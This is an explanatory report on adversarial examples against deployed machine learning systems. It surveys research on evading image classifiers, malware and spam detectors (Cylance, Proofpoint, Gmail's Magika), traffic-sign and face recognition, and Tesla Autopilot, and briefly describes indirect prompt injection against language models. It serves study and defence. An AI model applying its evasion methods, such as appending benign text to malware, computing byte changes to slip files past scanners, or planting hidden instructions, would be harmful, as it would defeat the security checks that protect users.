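# Adversarial examples as a real-world attack: have coordinated attacks on deployed machine learning systems caused significant harm?

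## What adversarial examples are and what the question asks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model misjudges it. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a computer file or a piece of text, and the model may be a spam filter, a face recognition camera or a chatbot that reads web pages. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a picture of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

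In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early work on such attacks to 1988 and dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. The name dates from 2013, when researchers found the same weakness in the neural networks that had just transformed image recognition. Interest then grew rapidly, and NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

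There are far fewer reports of anyone using the technique to do damage. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, write that there are "very few cases" in which real adversaries computed an attack from a model's own mathematics and caused specific harm to a system in use. The answer to whether coordinated attacks of this kind have ever caused significant harm depends a good deal on what counts as an adversarial example.

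### How a small change flips a decision

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A digital picture is such a list. In the images of handwritten digits used in much of the early research, each of the 784 pixels has one number for its brightness. The classifier computes a score for every possible label and picks the label with the highest score. If there are only two labels, such as "block" and "allow", it can use a single score, blocking everything above zero and allowing everything below. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until the scores are right on a large collection of examples with known labels.

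Nothing in this procedure guarantees that two nearly identical inputs will get the same label. Write f for the classifier, x for the input and d for a change to it. The standard definition of an adversarial example asks for a small d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x),

while the thing in the picture stays what it was. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term, framed this as a search. Given a picture and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier return that label, on condition that every pixel keeps a brightness an image can hold. An attacker who insists on one particular wrong label is mounting a targeted attack. An attacker who will settle for any mistake is mounting an untargeted one, which is easier.

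Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest explanation of why a small d exists. An example is a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.2 or −0.2, adds the results and a constant, and blocks the picture if the total is above zero. One picture scores +1.2, so the classifier blocks it.

Now an attacker who knows the weights changes each input by 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 off the score. Together, the 1,000 changes lower the score by 2.0, from +1.2 to −0.8, so the picture goes through.

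A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of just over 0.006 would have been enough. In general, if the attacker can change each of n inputs by ε (epsilon) and the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays tiny. With ten inputs, the same attack would have moved the score by only 0.02.

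The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the attacker had tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, most of the effects would have cancelled out, leaving a typical shift of about 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in experiments with handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left the classifier right about half the time, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong made the classifiers wrong every time.

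A neural network has many layers of weights, so an attacker can't tell from any single weight which way to change a given pixel. The attacker instead uses the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error grows as each input rises. Software can compute it in one pass through the network, by the same method developers use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction given by the gradient. For the panda, that amount was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

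Researchers disagree about whether the linear arithmetic explains why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a network behaves almost linearly near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found many separate linear regions between a picture and its adversarial version, which contradicts the assumption. The worked example is therefore exact for linear classifiers and only a guide to intuition for other models, though the attacks work on both.

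Developers can make a model more robust, meaning that computed changes to its input alter its answers less often, by training it on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed such examples into the training data for handwritten digits, the error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But after more than a decade of work, nobody has built a fully robust model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call small changes to images a "toy" problem and judge even that one largely unsolved. So if real attacks are rare, it is not because engineers have fixed the flaw.

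### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in the worked example knew every weight in the model. An attack by someone who has the model's parameters, perhaps because the owner has published them, is called a white-box attack. Many commercial models are closed, and an outsider has two options for attacking those.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the model's outputs. One method is to send many slightly different versions of a picture and use the differences in output to estimate how to change the picture to cause an error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

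The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes the change using full knowledge of its parameters, and then uses the result against the target. This works because models that do the same job tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset, although their results varied widely. Digits altered to fool one model completely produced error rates of 2% to 87% in another, depending on the pair. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) points out that a company that returns only a label and hides its model's scores gives attackers less information, but the same inputs still fool the model, and a substitute model will help attackers find them.

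Nasr and colleagues tested how much keeping a model secret hinders an attacker, on a small model that Google uses to recognise file types. When they changed ten bytes of a file, attacks computed on the model itself succeeded about 90% of the time. Attacks computed on a single retrained copy succeeded 35% of the time, but the rate rose towards 90% as the researchers trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) also attacked large commercial models, altering images so that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would describe a scene other than the one in the picture. Their transfer attacks succeeded in up to 93% of attempts, even though they sent the target no queries beforehand.

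Researchers use the labels "white-box," "gray-box" and "black-box" loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared definitions across published papers and found that some white-box attackers have the training data and others do not, and that one paper's gray-box attacker knows as much as another's white-box attacker. NIST includes the training data in white-box knowledge. A claim of black-box success therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was given.

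### Fooling a model and defeating a system

Attackers face a deployed system, meaning a product or service in real use, in which the model is one part alongside filters, rules and human reviewers.

Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with the help of a co-author at the company, shows how much else there can be. Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture with a link has to get through four layers:

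- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
- The access layer checks whether the account came by its permission to post legitimately, since fake and stolen accounts do most of the damage.
- The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting too fast.
- The application layer examines the content itself.

Only this last layer contains the kind of image classifier that research papers usually attack. Someone whose post disappears typically cannot tell which layer caught it, and the automation layer is meant to block the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks rely on. The system may also respond differently to the same post at different times.

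Most research leaves this out. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. A failure rate measured on a model alone covers one component of a system, and how much damage could follow depends on the other components.

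A system is not always safer than the models inside it, though. Nasr and colleagues attacked a model that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type so that the right scanner can examine it. The model does not detect malware itself, but if an attacker fools it, the attachment may never reach the right scanner.

An attack can succeed even when the model is correct. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment in which pictures changed into different ones when the system resized them, so the model correctly labeled an image other than the one submitted. In another experiment, real cars stopped for flat "phantom" figures because their makers had reasonably designed them to give priority to anything shaped like a person.

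### The narrow sense and the broad sense

The researchers who named adversarial examples meant ordinary inputs altered by what Goodfellow and colleagues called "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations." *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by how close it lies to a real, correctly handled input.

That definition requires the change to be both small and computed, but later computed changes have not always been small. NIST's taxonomy describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. Researchers computed both designs, and anyone can see them. For a question about attacks, computation is the more useful criterion because it distinguishes the method in the research literature from the tricks spammers have always used. An adversarial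 perturbation is a change to an input that someone has computed, using a model or its outputs, to make a model err. In the narrow sense, only adversarial perturbations count as adversarial examples.

In the broad sense, an adversarial example is defined by the attacker's intent. OpenAI's 2017 article defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", without mentioning the size of the change or the method. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted this definition and used it to criticize much of the field (Goodfellow co-authored both texts). In their view, the important thing is that an adversary supplied the input. They sorted attackers by what each has to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but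 the audience will tolerate odd cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the rest of the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold up anything.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would need an altered input that no human could distinguish from the original, but they found no compelling example. Spam and malware, by contrast, had for years involved real attackers with money at stake.

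All of these cases are "evasive inputs", meaning inputs that someone has altered, by computation or guesswork, so that a model misjudges them. In the broad sense, every evasive input is an adversarial example. NIST's usage falls somewhere between the broad and narrow senses. Its taxonomy describes adversarial examples as similar to the original input, but its list of real-world evasion attacks includes people who wore masks or wigs during identity checks.

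The answer can depend on which definition is used, as an invented case shows. Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to block listings for counterfeit handbags. Thirty sellers, following a shared guide, crop the logos out of their photographs and blur the stitching, and within a month they sell $4 million worth of fakes to people who believe them genuine. Under the broad definition, this is a coordinated attack with adversarial examples that caused significant harm, but under the narrow one it is ordinary fraud with a photo editor, because nobody computed the changes to the images. If the guide came with a program that used a downloaded model to compute faint pixel changes, the attack would also count under the narrow definition, even with the same sellers, buyers and losses.

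The marketplace might never find out which of the two had happened. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it is extremely difficult to prove whether an evasive input came from a gradient or an educated guess, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Some cases are also hard to classify. A seller who uploads five versions of a photograph and keeps the one that gets through has used the model's decisions, though most people would call that guesswork. A script that does this thousands of times, using each decision to choose the next attempt, is carrying out a black-box attack.

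Both senses of the question are useful because they address different worries. The narrow question is whether the kind of attack that researchers have studied so heavily has happened in the real world, and the broad one is whether people get hurt when somebody fools a machine learning model by any means. Much of the disagreement over whether adversarial examples are a "real" threat comes from some people answering the narrow question while others have the broad one in mind.

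Both definitions are harder to apply to language models. Rando and colleagues point out that success is easy to define for an attack on a picture, because the change is small and the label is wrong. A language model produces free text, so what counts as a failure is often a matter of opinion, and there is no natural limit on how far an attacker may alter the input. The most important case here is the hidden instruction, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a page, email or file so that a language model reading it follows the attacker's instructions. A hidden instruction written in plain words is an adversarial example only in the broad sense. Researchers can also compute strings of characters that steer a language model, and those would qualify in the narrow sense too, but Rando and colleagues found that attacks written by people still outperformed the automated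 ones.

### The terms of the question

The answer depends largely on what "attack", "coordinated", "deployed" and "significant" mean. An attack requires someone to have altered the input in order to make the model err, so a stop sign blown over by the wind does not count. It is coordinated if it belongs to a planned series of attacks with one goal, carried out by one group or by several people using shared tools. The target is deployed if customers, the public or an institution were relying on it at the time, which excludes a researcher's private copy of a commercial model. Harm is significant if people outside the experiment lost money, safety, liberty or something else important, and the exact threshold is best set before looking at the cases.

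The evidence varies widely in kind. Experiments on software and physical tests on cars, cameras and faces establish what an attacker could do. Records from deployed detectors and scans of the web for hidden instructions come closer to showing what attackers actually try. Evidence of harm comes from incident databases, fraud cases and accounts from war and protest, all of which depend on somebody having noticed the attack and reported it. Surveys of practitioners and models of attackers' costs bear on why anyone would choose this method when, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, easier ones are usually available.

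## Experiments against software, from research models to Gmail

Most of the evidence on adversarial examples comes from experiments in which researchers attacked models they had trained or downloaded themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 conference papers and found that 89% considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks, although Facebook's spam defence, for example, also relies on simpler models and hand-written rules. Experiments on images made up 63% of the papers. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious reason to fool a detector, and more than a quarter did not mention economics.

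Apruzzese and colleagues consider the individual papers sound. They object that the many experiments on image classifiers, taken together, reveal a lot about image classifiers but rather little about the systems that criminals are trying to get past.

Each experiment also gives the attacker an advantage, such as knowledge of the model, permission to send it thousands of queries, or an audience that won't notice odd pixels. Some researchers have measured how the success rate changes without these advantages.

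### Attacking a model without its data

In a typical transfer experiment, the attacker doesn't have the target model but does have the exact pictures and labels used to train it. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, thought this was backwards, since companies often describe their models in public but rarely share their labelled data. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone hoping to obtain drugs would want to fool the model, but could not send it test pictures and would not know which grades of pain it distinguishes.

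To imitate this, the researchers trained pairs of image classifiers, a target and a substitute, and varied how many categories and training pictures the two shared. Their transfer attacks used no queries and allowed changes of up to 0.3 to each input value, far more than the 0.007 that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon. They measured success by how many percentage points the target's accuracy fell.

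On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell by 35 points when the two models shared half their categories and three quarters of the pictures in them. This was a larger drop than for any neighbouring combination, including those where the models had more in common. On CIFAR-100, another collection, attacks did better on average when the models shared fewer categories. On the smaller CIFAR-10, they were less successful when the models shared more pictures. Richards and colleagues could not explain these patterns. On the two larger collections, results also varied more from one run to the next when the models had less in common, which makes the attack less dependable for someone who has only one attempt before the defender notices.

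Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, summarize this work as a success rate of "33% or lower", against 100% for a white-box attack. Raff was an author of both papers. The summary is a little too simple, partly because of the 35-point result and partly because accuracy can't fall by more than its starting level. A model that is right 60% of the time can lose at most 60 points even if every attack works, so the real gap is somewhat narrower than 33 against 100.

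The attacker can also recover some of the effectiveness lost when the substitute and target models have different categories. Richards and colleagues modified their attack to hide randomly chosen categories of the substitute at each step, so that the perturbation didn't depend on any category the target might lack. This made the results much more consistent and gave the attacker a minimum effect to rely on. Training both models on adversarial examples, a standard defence, worked less well than expected. When the two models had few categories in common, it left the target up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack.

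More recent attacks succeed much more often with little information, if they can send a few queries. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, seeing only the verdict, "malicious" or "benign", and never a score. Their program trains on a substitute detector, where it learns which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to try the result on the target. With up to 20 queries per app, it evaded the target 78.8% of the time on average across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. When the two had the same design, the rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries.

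The experiment's control, a version of the program that added harmless code at random and queried the target at random moments, still succeeded 59.4% of the time. So about three quarters of the success came from having suitable code to add and being allowed to try repeatedly, and the rest came from learning where to put the code. McFadden and colleagues also report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for unaltered malware from 2022, and they had to restrict their tests to apps that every detector caught. All seven detectors came from the research literature, so the figures don't apply to any product on sale.

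### What people notice and what compression removes

Attackers who have to work through queries often make changes that a person can see, unlike those in panda-style demonstrations. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared three established black-box methods for making an image classifier call a cat a dog (SimBA, SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack) with the paper's own method, ECLIPSE. In the study, 127 people rated altered and unaltered pictures on a scale from "not altered" to "very much visible". More than half rated the pictures from SimBA and the Square Attack "very much visible".

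The same researchers saved altered pictures as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and checked whether the attack still worked. They counted the attack on a picture as still working if the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer dropped by less than five percentage points.

| Method | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" | Pictures that survived compression |
|---|---|---|
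| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 1% |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 19% |
| SimBA | 27% | 2% |
| Square Attack | 9% | 15% |

The method whose changes people found hardest to see almost never survived compression. ECLIPSE offers the best compromise between being hard to see and surviving compression, but it looks better in the table than it would in use. The compression test allowed twice as much change to each picture as the survey did, so the pictures that survived would presumably have looked worse than the ratings suggest.

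On the other hand, Panebianco and colleagues asked people to look for signs of alteration. Someone scrolling past the same picture would be less suspicious, and in many attacks nobody looks at the altered part, which may be, for example, the individual bytes of an email attachment.

ECLIPSE also needed many queries, a median of 8,125 per picture. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to spread these over several accounts and pay for them. Researchers commonly use the number of queries to measure how hard an attack is to carry out, reasoning that each one costs money and risks detection.

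### A contest that counted queries

In 2021 a group of security practitioners ran a contest in evading phishing detectors. They gave contestants ten phishing pages (fake login pages used to steal passwords) and seven machine learning detectors. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that it looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could submit as often as they liked over 42 days. The organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by how few queries they had used.

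Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By query count, the usual measure of effort, the fourth-place attack took about 30 times as much effort as the winning one. The organisers gave Apruzzese and colleagues the submission records, which point to a different conclusion.

The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky. They planned to copy the detectors by sending them large numbers of queries, until they saw on the public leaderboard that the leading team had used only a few hundred. They then rewrote the pages by hand, using their expert knowledge of how web pages work, and made their last submission on the final day. The third-place team was one person, who finished on day 12. The fourth team's queries were evidently automated and probably took little human effort. If the teams had been ranked by how little work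 they did, the order could well have been reversed, but we can't tell from the records because the winners spent some of their 42 days waiting to see what their rivals would do.

A criminal who can automate queries and has no deadline might therefore prefer an attack that uses 9,982 queries to one that uses 320, but only if the detector answers them all. The contest's detectors returned an exact probability for every query and never blocked anyone. To test a phishing page against one commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, an attacker would have to buy the product, publish the page and wait to see whether it was added to a blocklist. The phishing pages in that company's logs mostly relied on cruder tricks, such as blurred logos.

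### Two disclosures against security products

Products that customers run on their own machines give outsiders a better opportunity. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber described how it got past Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious.

The researchers had a copy of the software and could read every file's score in its detailed logs, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. They took the program apart and found that it turned each file into 7,000 measurements, many of which depended on the text inside the file. They also found a short list of exceptions for particular harmless programs, including a well-known online game. They suspected that Cylance had trained the model to give higher scores to files resembling those programs.

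They tested the idea by appending text from the game to a copy of Mimikatz, a widely used hacking tool. Its score rose from −852 to 999. The same method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The text went at the end of the file, so the malware ran as before, which they confirmed on virtual machines protected by Cylance.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. The center judged the effort required to be low in either case.

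Skylight published on July 18 without first warning Cylance, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. By July 21, Cylance had released a patch and declared the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining measurements almost certainly left attackers enough room to find something similar. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

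It is debatable whether this was an adversarial example in the narrow sense. The researchers did not compute a gradient, and their main idea was an educated guess. But they then used the model to compute a smaller change, by comparing the game's text with the model's own tables to find the parts that mattered. This cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

Skylight's chief executive called the bypass a "world-first, proven global attack" in a press report that the AI Incident Database now holds alongside accounts of actual harm. He and his colleague had proved only that the method worked on machines they controlled. Raff and colleagues, who reviewed the best-known "real-world" cases, class the bypass as a disclosure, meaning that a third party found a flaw that criminals would have good reason to exploit, but nobody confirmed that any had. Anyone could obtain the software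 and study it at leisure, and Raff and colleagues regard this as one of the few situations in which a company really needs a robust model.

They put a 2019 case involving the email security company Proofpoint in the same class. Proofpoint's software wrote spam scores into the hidden headers of emails. Researchers trained a copy of the model on those scores and studied it to learn how to word an email to get a better score. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, warns that attackers could do this "with a goal of delivering malicious emails." AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers did use what they had learned to bypass the live system.

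Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a much milder problem, with a severity of 3.7 out of 10, or "low". According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate result in one spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block anything. That engine had no part in detecting malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient in real time, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, so whatever an attacker learned from old scores would soon be out of date.

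Proofpoint had an interest in making the flaw sound small, but its objection is reasonable. The catalogue entry describes only an improved score from one model, which does not guarantee that an email gets delivered. Proofpoint did accept that the flaw affected every version of its main email product, and advised customers how to stop the scores from leaking.

### The Gmail study

Nasr and colleagues' study of Gmail is the most complete test of a deployed system, because they attacked a model, traced the effects through the rest of the system and then helped repair it.

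Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on every file. It first compares each attachment with known malware. If nothing matches, it sorts the file by type for a specialised scanner. A neural network called Magika does part of this sorting, reading only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google adopted Magika because it recognised many file types better than the older rules did, and credited it with sending 11% more files to specialised scanners.

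Google had also released Magika to the public, including its parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail was running the same version, and confirmed it by sending sample files through Gmail and observing how it handled them. An attacker who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to a model that Gmail used. Magika's developers had said publicly that they had not designed it to withstand adversarial examples, but Gmail came to depend on it for some file types.

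The attack adapts a method developed for language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence Magika's output, tries replacements, keeps the most effective one and repeats the process. In a first trial with 1,130 files of 113 types, the attack could change any byte. Magika misidentified more than half the files after fewer than three changes.

That trial was unrealistic because changing the wrong byte can stop a file from opening. The researchers therefore changed only bytes that programs ignore, such as comments, and tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives. They fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing up to 13 bytes, and in every case when the number of changes was unlimited. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

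The 90% is a success rate against Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues write in their summary that the evasion allowed them to send malware over Gmail, but they demonstrated only a single case against the system as a whole and gave no success rate for it.

Getting even one file through took several further steps. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, to get past Gmail's first check. Gmail appeared to send any file with a name ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it, so they removed the ending. They also altered the file to mislead older tools for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered the message to a second account of their own. The PDF still opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the ending first. Nasr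 and colleagues accept that the missing ending would make the attack less effective, because some people hesitate to open a file without a familiar one.

The researchers got permission from the Gmail team before testing the live service, and they sent the malware only to themselves. These precautions were responsible, and they also limit the evidence. The study proves that someone could have got malware into a Gmail inbox with a computed perturbation, but it contains no sign that anyone had. The researchers did not report searching Gmail's past traffic for files altered in this way, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

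Keeping the model private was not enough, because transfer attacks still worked against a secret retrained version. Having the private model read different parts of the file helped only until the attacker had enough substitute models to get the success rate back above 90%. Training on adversarial examples gave some protection, but it lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when it covered attacks of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to 15.

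They chose to scramble the file with a secret key before passing it to the model. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for a model to learn from, but an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will change the model's input. Even after training 512 substitute models with keys of their own, an attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

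Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that having to change fifty bytes may not sound like much of an obstacle. Malware does not have to look right to a person, so an attacker can change hundreds of bytes. The count is mainly useful for comparing defences. The new model can still fail when enough bytes change, even at random, and an attacker who obtained the key or could send a very large number of queries would have more success than one making random changes. The researchers say they aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, not to make it robust.

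Malware developers also run experiments. The security company Sophos found a code repository that included a laboratory for building malware and testing successive versions against three commercial security products: Sophos's own, CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's Windows Defender. AI had a limited role, mostly in coordinating the work. A laboratory like this lets its owners test malware against a detector as often as they like before the intended victim sees anything. Contestants in the phishing contest had the same kind of access, which Facebook tries to deny its spammers.

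## Physical tests on cars, cameras and faces

Someone attacking a car or a security camera can usually only put an object in front of it, and can't choose the exact bytes the system receives, as they could when submitting a file. The pixel values the camera records depend on the distance, the angle and the light. Until 2016, nobody knew whether a computed change would still fool a system after being captured by a camera.

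### From the printer to the camera

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered pictures to fool Inception v3, an image classifier to which they had full access. They used the method behind the panda example and two finer methods that take many small steps. They printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the photographs to the classifier.

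When the panda method changed each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, the classifier got 64% of the photographs wrong. It got 20% of the unaltered photographs wrong, so the attack raised the error rate by about 44 percentage points.

The method that reduced accuracy most on digital images was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. It pushed each picture towards the label to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability, and cut accuracy to 1% before printing. In the photographs, accuracy recovered to 60%, only 11 points below the figure for unaltered pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photography disturb the exact relationships between pixels on which finer changes depend.

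An attacker who can choose the picture is more likely to succeed. When the researchers used only pictures that the classifier had already got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the panda method succeeded in 95% of photographs. They had not tried to make the changes survive being photographed, so more specialised attacks would probably do better.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Physical attacks are harder to carry out on roads than in offices. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues listed the difficulties in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). The distance and angle between camera and sign change as a car approaches, and light and weather vary. The attacker can't alter the background. Changes to the sign that are too faint for the camera to register have no effect, and printers can't reproduce every colour.

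Their answer was to look for a single change that works on average over many views of the same sign. The search minimises

λ‖M·d‖ + P(d) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y).

As before, f is the classifier and d is the change. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and y is the label the attacker wants. J measures how far the classifier is from giving that label. Tᵢ shifts and turns the change to match the position of the sign in each picture. M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and the researchers shaped it to look like graffiti. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and P penalises colours that a printer can't produce.

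The researchers tested the result on two sign classifiers they had built themselves, with full knowledge of both. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the laboratory. Some of these results were close. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%. When the researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

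A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, but the researchers located the sign by hand and cropped every picture to it. When they cropped more randomly, the classifier chose the speed limit 70% of the time on average, although it still got the sign wrong 90% of the time. Other researchers soon tried the stickers on detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not work. Eykholt and colleagues, who had supplied data for that test, reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector called YOLO.

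Researchers have continued to test attacks on standalone models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of close to 80% for patches placed along the edges of traffic signs. The attackers had full knowledge of the sign classifier, and the signs were A4 printouts, much smaller than real ones.

### A sticker on a hat

People can wear adversarial perturbations to avoid face recognition. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) printed rectangular stickers for the front of a hat. They attacked a public version of ArcFace, a model that turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The system's operator sets the minimum score for a match.

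The researchers had full access to the model and used photographs of each of ten people to compute a separate sticker for that person. The stickers tended to resemble raised eyebrows. Wearing one usually lowered the similarity score between the wearer and their reference photograph by more than 0.5, and only one of the ten still scored above 0.2.

Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it would depend on the threshold the operator sets. At any of the ArcFace thresholds they cite, which range from 0.328 to 0.823, at least nine of the ten people would have gone unrecognised. The effect was weaker when four of the participants tilted their heads or changed the lighting, and weaker still on other models from the same public collection. The participants also had to pull their hats down to their eyes.

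This test did not include any commercial products. The stickers only stop the model from recognising the wearer, whereas face-verification fraud usually requires passing as someone else.

### Cars that people can buy

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a real car. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* identifies the car as a Model S 75. The lab's researchers had already broken into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, so they could feed it pictures directly and read its outputs.

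They started with the wipers, which the car turns on when a neural network judges that the windscreen is wet. They raised the network's rain score for one picture from 0.01 to 0.82 by repeatedly adjusting 50 random noise patterns. Nobody can alter every pixel of what a camera sees on a real road, so they computed a pattern to show on a television in front of the car, and the wipers came on. Tesla replied that drivers would not face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

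The lab also hid a lane line from the car, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Making the car detect a false line was easier. The researchers put small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car, which was steering itself, mistook them for the continuation of its right-hand lane line and drove into the oncoming lane.

Tencent Keen Security Lab does not report how many times it ran this test or how often the test succeeded. It also does not describe computing a pattern for the stickers, so they may be adversarial examples only in the broad sense. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Experts interviewed for FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the work highlighted safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous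 vehicles.

In the same year, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. An attack that works on one system may not work on others, so Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). All four came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

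The researchers reproduced three published attacks for hiding signs, including the stop-sign stickers, and computed each one on two substitute models. On sunny afternoons, they drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Not every car could recognise both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, and they tried each one three times.

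The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded on all three runs, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. None of the original code was public, so flawed reimplementations could explain some of the failures. But on the models used to compute the attacks, two of the three reimplementations performed about as well as the originals and the third did better.

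### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the reason. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory.

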